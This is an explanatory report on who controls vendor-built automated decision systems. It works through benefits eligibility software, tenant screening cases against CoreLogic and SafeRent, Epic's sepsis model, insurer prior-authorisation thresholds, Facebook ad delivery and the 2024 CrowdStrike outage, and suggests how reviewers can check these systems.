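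Mistakes in turning policy into code are common, whoever does the programming. In the mid-2000s, programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, according to the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, whose work the IHPI extract describes. Some denied Medicaid to pregnant women. An agency can catch such mistakes only if its staff can read the rules as the software applies them and compare them with the law. In Tennessee, staff would need a version of the eligibility rules that a caseworker could follow and a record of which rules the system had used for each person.

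### When the agency owns the system

The agencies in these four cases struggled to explain or correct decisions, but that does not prove that buying systems from outsiders was the cause. Comparing them with agencies that owned their systems helps test this.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone calls to report that a child may be at risk, the tool gives a score from 1 to 20, meant to reflect how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. Staff use the score when deciding whether to investigate. University researchers developed the tool, but the county owns it. The county has published descriptions of how it works and commissioned an ethical review and an independent evaluation.

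Because the county kept good records, researchers could do the kind of reproduction that Arkansas's department could not. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a fault fed the tool wrong information, so some of the scores on the screen were incorrect. They calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even without knowing about the fault. Staff could do this because they had other information about the family and the authority to disagree.

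The county can explain the tool, but that has not settled whether the tool is fair. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had followed the scores alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. Staff's actual decisions reduced this to 9%. The county knows enough about the tool to change it, and it decides how much of that knowledge to share. It does not tell families their scores, so a parent is no better placed to challenge one than Idaho's participants were.

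The comparison with Arkansas is also imperfect. Allegheny's tool advises staff, while Arkansas's algorithm set the hours of care, and Allegheny had outside researchers with the time and data to examine its tool. The county's advantage may come as much from these differences as from owning the tool.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer warning against relying on ownership, because the government's own departments designed and ran it. From 2015 the government used it to recover what it believed were overpaid benefits. The method took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and truthfully reported no income in the second half. The method would assume she had earned A$1,000 every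 fortnight, including when she was on benefits, and generate a debt. Recipients then had to prove they didn't owe the money, often with payslips several years old.

Robodebt would do well on the first two parts of the check. Officials could explain any debt in a sentence and reproduce it on a calculator, and no vendor prevented them from changing the method. They could also have known that the method was wrong, because lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was not consistent with the law. The government went ahead and unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

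The check can reveal that an agency lacks control, but passing it does not show that the agency uses its control well. In Robodebt, one party held all the powers and used them for an unlawful aim. A vendor that had to approve the method might have objected, although one that earned money from each debt would have had little reason to. Once an agency passes, the reviewer should therefore also check whether someone outside the team that runs the system can force it to change. In Australia, the courts and the royal commission took several years to do so.

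### The new Medicaid work requirements

A law that Congress passed in July 2025 will be the next large test of this kind in the United States. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid must show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or that they qualify for an exemption. States have to change their eligibility systems to check this, and many depend on the companies that already run those systems, such as Deloitte.

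Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) warns that millions of people will probably lose coverage under the rules, and that millions more could lose it through red tape or administrative errors, depending on how states carry out the rules. A procedural termination is a loss of coverage caused by a problem in the process, such as a missing form, rather than a finding that the person is ineligible. The organisation campaigns for benefit recipients, and its warning is a forecast, but some evidence supports it. Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, before a federal judge stopped it. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in the state and found that more than 95% of those the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

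The check works well on these systems because each decision depends on a few facts. Suppose a woman cleans offices for two companies, working 50 hours a month for one and 35 for the other. Her 85 hours meet the requirement. If the second company's payroll is missing from the database the state's system searches, the system will find only 50 hours and may end her coverage. To explain this, a caseworker needs to see which databases the system searched, how many hours it found in each, and which exemptions it considered. If the screen shows only "requirement not met", the caseworker cannot tell whether a payroll record is missing or the woman has stopped working, and will probably ask her for documents she doesn't know she needs.

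The law exempts people who are medically frail, and a state may try to identify them automatically from the diagnoses in their medical records. Someone has to turn "medically frail" into a list of diagnosis codes, and if a vendor does it, the state may not know which conditions are missing. Something similar went wrong in Arkansas in 2016, when the software mishandled two common conditions and nobody at the department noticed.

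A state can look for such gaps before the rules take effect. It can invent a few hundred cases, have its own staff work out the correct answer for each from the law, and run them through the vendor's system. The cases should include people with two jobs, people with irregular hours, and someone with each condition that the state believes makes a person medically frail. Any difference between the two sets of answers is a mistake either in the software or in how staff read the law. The state should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the system, because a change can introduce errors in cases that previously came out right.

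States will also have to decide what happens when the system finds nothing. They could follow Michigan, where silence counted against the claimant, or keep people covered until an employee has looked at the case. The second option would take more staff time and pay benefits to some people who are no longer eligible. The choice belongs to the state, but a vendor may well end up making it if nobody at the agency asks how the software is set up.

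## Checking who supplies the data and who sets the thresholds

An organisation may be able to explain a result but not change it, because the result depends on data that may have come from another firm and on settings that someone else may have chosen. A reviewer can check who supplied the data and who chose the settings by tracing one decision.

To check the data supply, the reviewer picks an input that is wrong or out of date, then asks who can correct it and whether the correction will reach the organisation that made the decision. A data broker usually holds a copy of a record that a court, bank or employer created, so correcting the broker's copy leaves the original unchanged. If the original is corrected, the copies that brokers have already sold still contain the error.

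To check the settings, the reviewer finds the threshold, or any similar rule, and asks who can change it. Whoever can change it has real control only if they have a fair idea of how a change will affect people and no other party's choices cancel the effect.

### A shoplifting charge in Connecticut

In July 2015 Mikhail Arroyo had an accident that left him unable to walk or talk. A court appointed his mother, Carmen, as his conservator to act on his behalf. In April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and she applied for him to live with her in the building where she rented a flat. WinnResidential, which managed the building, refused him because of a criminal record.

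Carmen Arroyo and a housing charity sued CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the company that had supplied the record through a screening product called CrimSAFE. The trial judge's findings, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), trace the record from its source to the refusal:

1. About a year before the accident, the authorities in Pennsylvania charged Arroyo with shoplifting. The charge was still pending in 2016.
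2. CoreLogic held the charge in a database of more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions, which it sorts into 36 types of offence.
3. WinnResidential had chosen which records would count. For each type of offence, a customer enters a "lookback period", the age in years at which CrimSAFE starts to ignore a record. There are separate periods for convictions, which can run to 99 years, and for charges, which can run to seven.
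4. On 26 April 2016 the manager at the building typed in Arroyo's name, date of birth and address. CrimSAFE matched him to the charge and displayed "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and to follow the building's own policies.
5. The manager told Carmen Arroyo that WinnResidential had refused her son, and gave her CoreLogic's telephone number on a sticky note.

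The manager could not verify the record because her screen showed only that there was a criminal court action in Pennsylvania. CrimSAFE shows every user the full record unless the customer unticks a box, and WinnResidential had unticked it for staff at its buildings. An executive explained that the company feared commissions would influence the staff's decisions. Senior managers could see the record, but nothing in the findings indicates that any of them looked at it before the refusal.

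Each company then referred the question to the other. WinnResidential prepared a letter, which the family never received, saying that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give reasons for it. WinnResidential later told Connecticut's human rights commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record and trusted its vendor's results. Carmen Arroyo learned the reason in December 2016, eight months after the refusal.

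### Who could correct the record

The charge was real, so CoreLogic had no error to correct. Only the authorities in Pennsylvania could withdraw the charge, and they did so in April 2017 after Carmen Arroyo sent the court her son's medical history. She did this without seeing CoreLogic's report, because she had learned about the charge from WinnResidential.

WinnResidential accepted her son that June, ten days after a hearing at the commission. The company and the building agreed to pay $50,000 to settle the complaint. It is unclear whether the company accepted him because the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential could have accepted him at any time, because CrimSAFE lets a customer record an acceptance despite a match.

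If a landlord rejects someone because of such a report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets that person get a free copy and dispute its accuracy. Carmen Arroyo asked for her son's file the day after the refusal. CoreLogic's staff told her in September that she needed a power of attorney, which her son was unable to grant. In November its lawyers agreed to accept proof that she was his conservator. But both copies she sent lacked the visible court seal the document needed to be valid, and she did not respond to three further messages.

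The trial judge ordered CoreLogic to pay $4,000 for demanding an impossible document. In February 2026 an appeals court reversed the order, reasoning that she had never sent a valid document even after learning what CoreLogic needed. Whichever court was right, the correction route had failed someone who had to act through another person. CoreLogic had never had such a request before, so its written procedure covered powers of attorney and referred anything unusual to a supervisor. A reviewer who tests a correction route with a straightforward case would miss this kind of problem, so it is better to use an awkward one, such as an applicant who has just changed her name.

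### Whom the courts held to have decided

Both courts found that WinnResidential made the decision. In the appeal, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit listed what the landlord controlled: the types and ages of records that counted, who could see them, the wording of messages and letters, whether to investigate further, and whether to accept the applicant.

The trial judge first asked whether the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, covered CoreLogic at all. The appeals judges held that it can cover a company that is not a landlord, but only if the company directly caused the refusal. In this case, several choices by WinnResidential came between CoreLogic's service and the harm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* had supported the Arroyos and urged the court to set the judgment aside.

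Carmen Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the refusal by not letting landlords screen for old records or for charges without a conviction. The judges replied that federal law allows companies to report charges less than seven years old, and that failing to restrict information was too remote from the harm to create liability. Even if the judges were right about the law, CoreLogic had some control over the outcome because it designed the form on which landlords enter their lookback periods. If the form had left out charges, CrimSAFE would not have flagged her son Mikhail, although a landlord who wanted to see charges could have bought CoreLogic's unfiltered product instead.

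CoreLogic also had some influence over what customers entered on the form. Its account managers told customers what others had chosen, while insisting that the decision was the customer's. One of its training slides warned that failing to fill in the form "will result in high declines", so a customer who left it blank got a strict screen. In a 2019 summary for WinnResidential, CoreLogic suggested "possibly" increasing the settings if there were problems with a "criminal element". The trial judge thought CoreLogic had no significant input, which seems fair in the case of WinnResidential, which manages over 120,000 homes, but a landlord with six flats might copy what other customers do.

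WinnResidential met both conditions for real control over its settings. It knew roughly what they did, because CoreLogic reviewed the results with its executives every quarter. In 2018, for example, CrimSAFE flagged 762 searches, or 2.2% of applicants. WinnResidential could also change the settings at any time without CoreLogic's help. The choice of settings matters a lot. For one pool of applicants, CoreLogic's unfiltered product reported records for 14%, while CrimSAFE reported them for only 6%.

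On 4 April 2016 the federal housing department advised landlords that they could not justify excluding people for arrests that had not led to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the advice on 15 April, and a WinnResidential vice president replied that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. Ten days after her reply, WinnResidential's settings flagged Arroyo over a charge that had not led to a conviction. WinnResidential controlled the rule, but it had arranged its work so that the person applying the rule could not tell when the rule gave a bad result.

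### A score that the landlord cannot see into

A similar case in Massachusetts involved the same vendor under its new name, SafeRent, but concerned a score instead of a list of records. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), the plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent combined credit history, bankruptcies, unpaid debts and evictions into a score from 200 to 800. They also alleged that each landlord chose the minimum score it would accept, but could not change the formula and did not know how much weight each factor had.

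Mary Louis, a Black woman, held a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent. The score did not account for vouchers. Metropolitan, a property manager, rejected her application because her score was too low. When she offered references from landlords and employers, it told her it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome". She and another applicant sued, claiming that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers.

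SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision, as Fortune (2024) reported. The judge let the housing discrimination claims go ahead. She wrote that, on the facts alleged, SafeRent "effectively controls the decision" because only SafeRent controlled how it calculated the scores. She distinguished the Connecticut case because it concerned a different product and the court had decided it after a trial.

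A minimum score gives a landlord much less control than a lookback period does. Anyone can understand a lookback rule such as "ignore shoplifting charges more than a year old". A minimum score lets the landlord decide how many people to accept, but gives it little say over which kind. Suppose two applicants both score 480. One has twice failed to pay her rent, and the other has old medical debts and a voucher that covers most of the rent. The landlord might well want only the second, but it will refuse both if the minimum is 500 and accept both if it is 450.

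Landlords could still overrule the score. Monica Douglas, the other plaintiff, appealed to a different property company with help from a local housing group, and that company eventually accepted her. Metropolitan's claim that it could not override the result therefore probably described its own policy, not a limit of the software. A reviewer who is told "the system won't let us" should ask to see what happens when a member of staff tries to override a result.

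The parties settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement was for $2.275 million and received final approval on 20 November 2024, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cohen Milstein. The terms last five years. According to a court filing from Cohen Milstein (2024), SafeRent must leave its score and any recommendation based on it out of reports under its "Affordable" model, unless an outside body such as the National Fair Housing Alliance has validated the score for people with vouchers. For SafeRent's other models, a landlord must certify that the applicant has no voucher before receiving a score.

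These terms remove the score in the cases where landlords were least able to notice that it was wrong, and they let outside experts supply the missing knowledge if SafeRent wants to bring it back. They give landlords no power over the formula. They also rely on landlords to certify truthfully, which SafeRent may find hard to check.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A hospital can learn what a vendor's score means by testing it on its own patients. Epic, which sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals, supplies a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model regularly updates each patient's score, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

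Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested this model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without. A perfect model would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

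The researchers also tried an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model would have raised alerts for 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. A lower threshold would have caught more of these patients but also raised more false alarms. The hospital could adjust this balance, but changing the threshold could not make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

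Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning hospitals do before using the model. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data. That gave hospitals some power to change the model as well as the threshold, so the 2021 figures do not describe the version a hospital would install today.

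Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) later also found that the older version did no better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The earlier figures had partly reflected what doctors already knew. A hospital that chose its threshold based on those figures would have overestimated how much warning the alerts gave.

Hospitals could at least stop the alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model in April 2020, when the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model began to raise spurious alerts.

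Many hospitals do not test the models they buy. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey with answers from 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record system. Only 61% of the hospitals with models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. A federal analysis of the following year's survey found that about four in five evaluated accuracy, although hospitals may have counted quite superficial checks. A hospital that has never tested its model can change the threshold, but it can only guess at the effect.

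### A threshold before the human reviewer

Some thresholds determine which cases get a closer look rather than which are refused. Many US health insurers require prior authorisation, so a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. EviCore, which the insurance group Cigna owns, handles these requests for many insurers. In October 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that EviCore used an algorithm to estimate each request's chance of approval. EviCore automatically approved requests whose chance was above a threshold and sent the rest to nurses and doctors. Some insiders called the threshold "the dial", and EviCore could adjust it to send more requests to review.

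EviCore replied that it did not use the algorithm to deny care, and that clinicians made those decisions. Even if that is true, the dial could still affect how many patients get treatment. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and the company sends 200 of them to its reviewers, who refuse a quarter, or 50. It then moves the dial and sends 400. The additional 200 are stronger requests, so the reviewers refuse only a tenth of them, or 20, but total refusals still rise from 50 to 70. The reviewers have applied the same standards as before, and a doctor who asks about one refusal will get a medical explanation without any mention of the dial.

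The reporting suggests that the vendor and the insurers could steer this system together, and that their control was directed at spending as well as at good medicine. EviCore had the dial and the records that showed its effects, while the insurers chose what kind of service to buy and received the savings. EviCore told insurers that they would save about three dollars for each dollar they spent on it, and under some contracts it kept part of the savings. Much of the evidence comes from former employees and internal documents, so it doesn't show how often anyone moved the dial or at whose request.

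To find out who controls decisions through the threshold, the reviewer needs a dated record of every change to it, the name of whoever asked for each change, and the approval rates before and after. Checking refused requests one at a time would not reveal this.

### Neutral settings and skewed delivery

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advertisement, and the platform's software then decides which of those people see it. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested who controls the result. They bought advertisements for different kinds of jobs and gave them the same target audience and budget. Facebook reported the sex of the people reached but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race, and arranged them so that Facebook's location reports showed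 which group had seen each advertisement.

The audiences were very different. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi company jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

These differences might have arisen because men and women clicked on different advertisements and the software learned from their clicks. To test this, the researchers made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still detect the picture. The skew persisted, so it must have come at least partly from Facebook's automatic analysis of the image. Price also played a part. More advertisers competed for women, which made them more expensive to reach, so advertisements with very small budgets went to more men.

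The advertiser's targeting setting therefore fails the second condition. An employer could target everyone in a state and still reach almost only men, because the platform made a further selection that the employer could not see or switch off. The employer still had some influence through its choice of picture and budget, but it would have to run its own experiment to learn how to use it.

Differences in qualifications might explain why a platform shows a job ad to more men than women, so Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) compared pairs of real jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. For example, they advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, which matched the existing difference between the companies'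 workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can avoid it.

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference between the two groups. It started using the system for housing ads in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit ads.

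Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the new system with real advertisements and found that it reduced the differences between groups but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts how many times people see an advertisement, not how many different people see it, so Meta can meet the target without giving more people the chance to apply.

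## Checking who can push an update: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

Even when a deployer understands its settings, they may not cover every way a vendor can change the system. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike let customers stay on older versions of its software to avoid new faults, but this did not protect them because the faulty file reached their computers by a different route.

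To check for this problem, a reviewer can list every route by which code, rules or data reach the deployer's machines, and ask of each route who can send an update, who can delay it, and who could repair the machines if it went wrong.

### Two routes for updates

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. A program called the sensor runs on each machine and either reports suspicious activity or blocks it, depending on the customer's settings. Falcon is therefore a decision system, although its decisions are about computer operations, not people.

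CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first was a new release of the sensor. CrowdStrike tested each release, ran it on its own machines, gave it to early adopters and then offered it to everyone. Customers decided which machines would run the newest release and which would stay one or two releases behind, so an airline could put the newest release on its office laptops and keep its check-in computers two releases back.

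The second kind, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, consisted of files of patterns for the sensor to look for. When CrowdStrike's engineers learned of a new attack method, they could describe it in a pattern and send it to sensors without releasing new software. Customers' version settings did not apply to these files, and customers could not hold them back. CrowdStrike's statement that customers "have complete control over the deployment of the sensor" was true of sensor releases but not of pattern files.

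CrowdStrike stresses that these files contain configuration data, not code. They can still cause harm, because new data can make unchanged code do something it has never done before.

### How one file crashed the machines

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that went unnoticed for almost five months:

1. On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. It could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data to one another. The definition for these patterns listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
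2. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning that any value would match, so they never made the sensor read the missing value.
3. In March and April CrowdStrike sent out four sets of patterns of this type. None of them used the 21st field, and they all worked.
4. On 19 July it sent two more sets, one of which required the sensor to check the 21st value. A program called the Content Validator had checked the new patterns but assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved them.
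5. The next time Windows notified a sensor of activity of this type, the sensor looked for the 21st value, read past the end of its list and found something that was not a valid memory address. It tried to read from that address anyway, and Windows crashed.

The whole computer crashed because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program has this kind of error, Windows can close it and keep running. CrowdStrike runs part of the sensor in the kernel so that it can see activity across the whole system, block harmful programs, and start before malware does. But because it starts so early, many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

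CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test in March, the success of the earlier files and the validator. Delta Air Lines (2024) alleges in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike that testing the file on a single computer would have revealed the fault. That is probably right, because programs on Windows use named pipes constantly. CrowdStrike has since started testing every new set of patterns.

The version settings might not have helped even if they had covered pattern files. Version 7.11 had been available for almost five months, so even customers who stayed two releases behind had probably installed it. Delaying updates protects customers from faults that show up soon after a release, but this one appeared only when a particular file arrived.

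### Recovery fell to the customers

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that were offline during that time were unaffected, but many that had crashed could not stay online long enough to download the corrected version. Delta says its staff had to repair computers one at a time and could not do it remotely. Four days after the outage, CrowdStrike added the file to a list of known bad files. This could repair some machines automatically if they had a strong network connection.

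By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). This figure counts reconnected sensors, so it does not show when customers' businesses had recovered.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta runs more than 4,000 flights a day, so it lost roughly a third of its schedule. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of their help.

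The difference between the two airlines suggests that a customer's own systems and choices affected how long the disruption lasted, but it doesn't show which ones mattered. Delta says it used Microsoft's software for some of its most critical servers and most of its staff's computers, so it may have had more to repair.

### Who held which component of control

| Component | CrowdStrike | Microsoft | Customers |
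|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the system does | Knew what each file contained and received data from connected sensors | Tested each sensor release, but not the pattern files sent later | Saw their own machines crash, with no warning |
| Setting aims and thresholds | Wrote the patterns | Set the rules for certifying software that runs in the kernel | Chose whether the sensor would report or block |
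| Changing the system | Could send new releases and new patterns | Could change Windows | Could hold back releases, but not patterns |
| Stopping it | Could withdraw a file, but not restart the crashed machines | Could refuse to certify a release | Could remove the product, but not decline a single file |
| Correcting a single result (here, one crashed machine) | Could publish instructions, and later rescue some machines | Could advise and offer tools | Could repair the machine by hand |

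CrowdStrike controlled whether the faulty file went out. It could have prevented the outage by testing the file on a real machine or by sending it to a few customers first, and it did not need anyone's agreement to do either. It did not know about the fault, but Thompson's point about ignorance applies here too, since a company that updates millions of computers should expect some files to be faulty.

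Recovery depended on both CrowdStrike, which knew how to repair the machines, and its customers, who had physical access to them. Once CrowdStrike had published instructions, the parties together had the knowledge and power that joint control requires. The customers had to do most of the work, although they could not have prevented the fault.

Microsoft's role is harder to judge. It certifies each new sensor release, and the tests use the latest pattern files available at the time. Files that CrowdStrike sends later can change what the certified software does without another test. Delta calls this a way of evading certification. It argues that the pattern files were part of the software because their names ended in ".sys", the usual ending for drivers, which are programs that let Windows work with devices or, as here, security software. CrowdStrike replies that the files are not drivers.

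Microsoft's certification probably would not have prevented the outage. CrowdStrike says that the mismatch between 20 inputs and 21 fields was already present in version 7.11, and that it has every release certified. Delta says instead that the July update added the 21st field and changed it to a wildcard. CrowdStrike's account is more plausible, because a wildcard would not have made the sensor read the missing value. However, CrowdStrike is the defendant, and no court has tested its account.

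Microsoft could also have kept other companies out of the kernel. It told the Wall Street Journal in July 2024 that it couldn't legally do so, because it had promised the European Commission in 2009 that rival security firms would get the same access to Windows as its own products. If so, Microsoft had this power under the physical version of the power test but not under the legal version.

### Remedies

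CrowdStrike repaired the immediate fault within weeks. The sensor now supplies all 21 values and checks the length of its list before reading from it. CrowdStrike also corrected the validator and hired two outside firms to review its code.

In August 2024, CrowdStrike announced two other changes that affect who has control. It now sends new patterns first to a small group of machines, then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each to watch for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install pattern files. A reviewer should still ask a customer to show the setting and say who chose it, since a customer that has left the default in place may not know how quickly it receives new files.

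If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed in time to protect the other 8.4 million. Staged release works well against faults that cause a crash almost at once, as this one did. It would do less against a fault that appears weeks later or only on unusual machines.

Letting customers choose when to accept a new file could weaken this protection, because each may wait for others to try it first, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. The vendor can solve it by running every file on its own machines and recruiting customers who agree to go first, preferably on computers they can spare for a day.

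Microsoft has started to make the kernel less necessary for security products. In 2025 it began to require the security firms in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and that June it announced a private preview of Windows features that would let their products run outside the kernel. The preview lets vendors build and test such products, but it does not move existing ones out of the kernel. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that a lot of work remained before a robust product could do without a kernel driver. A deployer should therefore ask which parts of its security software still run in the kernel.

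### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It said it had not enabled automatic updates because it wanted to control what reached its computers, and that CrowdStrike had sent the file anyway. It also cited a clause in which CrowdStrike promised not to introduce an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's systems. Stempel reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that Delta estimates the outage cost it $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

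CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims* reports that CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss eight of the nine counts in Delta's lawsuit and called some of the allegations "far-fetched". CrowdStrike has also sued Delta.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to continue with two main claims, gross negligence and computer trespass. Gross negligence means failing to take even slight care, and computer trespass here means knowingly accessing Delta's computers without permission. She also let Delta pursue part of its claim that CrowdStrike had made a fraudulent promise about back doors. Delta had already withdrawn other claims, including one for product liability.

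According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true, and Georgia's courts are especially reluctant to dismiss a case so early. The ruling therefore does not show that Delta's account is true.

Delta's trespass claim against CrowdStrike will probably depend on what Delta refused when it left automatic updates off. If the setting covered only sensor releases, CrowdStrike can argue that Delta never refused pattern files. Delta can answer that it could not have agreed to those files because, it says, CrowdStrike never told it that they could alter software in the kernel.

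A similar question about consent came up when a car owner sued Porsche over a software update. Porsche argued that the owner had authorised the access by agreeing to receive satellite radio transmissions. According to the law firm Seyfarth, a federal court let the claims for unauthorised access and trespass go ahead in 2021.

Whatever the court decides about permission, CrowdStrike was technically able to send the file. Delta's refusal could have blocked it only if the software had enforced that refusal. A reviewer who finds a contract clause forbidding a vendor to make changes should therefore also check whether the vendor is still technically able to make them.

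### The liability cap

Even if Delta wins, it may recover little of its loss. The companies' 2022 contract limits each side's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit-millions", which would be less than 2% of the $500 million Delta says it lost.

Georgia's courts have generally not let contracts excuse gross negligence, so Delta's gross negligence claim is probably especially valuable to it. But Delta's general arguments for going beyond the contract did not persuade Judge Ellerbe, according to CRN.

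The cap matters for control because CrowdStrike has less reason to spend money on preventing the next outage if it pays for only a small part of the damage. Even so, CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* reports about $178 million in outage-related expenses over two financial years, after insurance. Some customers may also have recovered money without going to court. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United's insurer claims third parties have already fully compensated the airline, although that is the insurer's argument for not paying.

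Delta's case is at an early stage. In its report for the quarter that ended 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed their claims because a law that deregulated the airlines overrode them (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026, and a passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

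Passengers can still sue Delta, and another federal judge has let a proposed class action over refunds go ahead. The US Department of Transportation closed its own investigation of the airline after concluding that Delta had paid refunds promptly. So far, passengers have been able to pursue the airline that sold them their tickets but not CrowdStrike.

### Speed against customer control

It makes sense to let security vendors send some updates without asking customers. Attackers change their methods quickly, and if new detection patterns came only with new releases, a customer two releases behind would be looking for old attacks. Many customers are also slow to install protection when the choice is theirs. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to more than 200,000 computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed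 it. A small firm with no technical staff is unlikely to test updates at all.

This argument is strongest for a file that blocks an attack already under way. The July file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour would probably have done customers very little harm. CrowdStrike sent urgent and routine files by the same fast route, so customers took the risk of immediate delivery even when they gained little from it.

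A rough calculation can help a customer decide how long to wait before installing an update. Suppose that one pattern file in 100,000 would cause an outage as costly as Delta's, and that waiting an hour would let Delta avoid it. The expected saving per file is Delta's $500 million loss divided by 100,000, or $5,000. Waiting makes sense unless an hour without the new patterns would cost Delta more than $5,000 on average. That seems unlikely for a routine file, but waiting could cost far more for one that blocks an attack on airlines. The failure rate here is invented, and a customer can't easily estimate the real one because the vendor has most of the records of past faults.

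Customers could balance speed and control by installing urgent files at once and routine ones after a few hours. They could also set a longer delay for computers that run check-in or hospital wards than for office laptops. The vendor would have to label the urgent files, and it might label too many as urgent to avoid blame for a missed attack. Customers could ask for a record of the labels and review it every few months.

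The problem extends beyond security software. In November 2025 the internet company Cloudflare suffered its worst outage in six years after a change made a configuration file larger than expected. Cloudflare sent the file to machines across its own network, where it caused crashes, so better customer settings would not have helped. The company needed to check its data files as carefully as its code.

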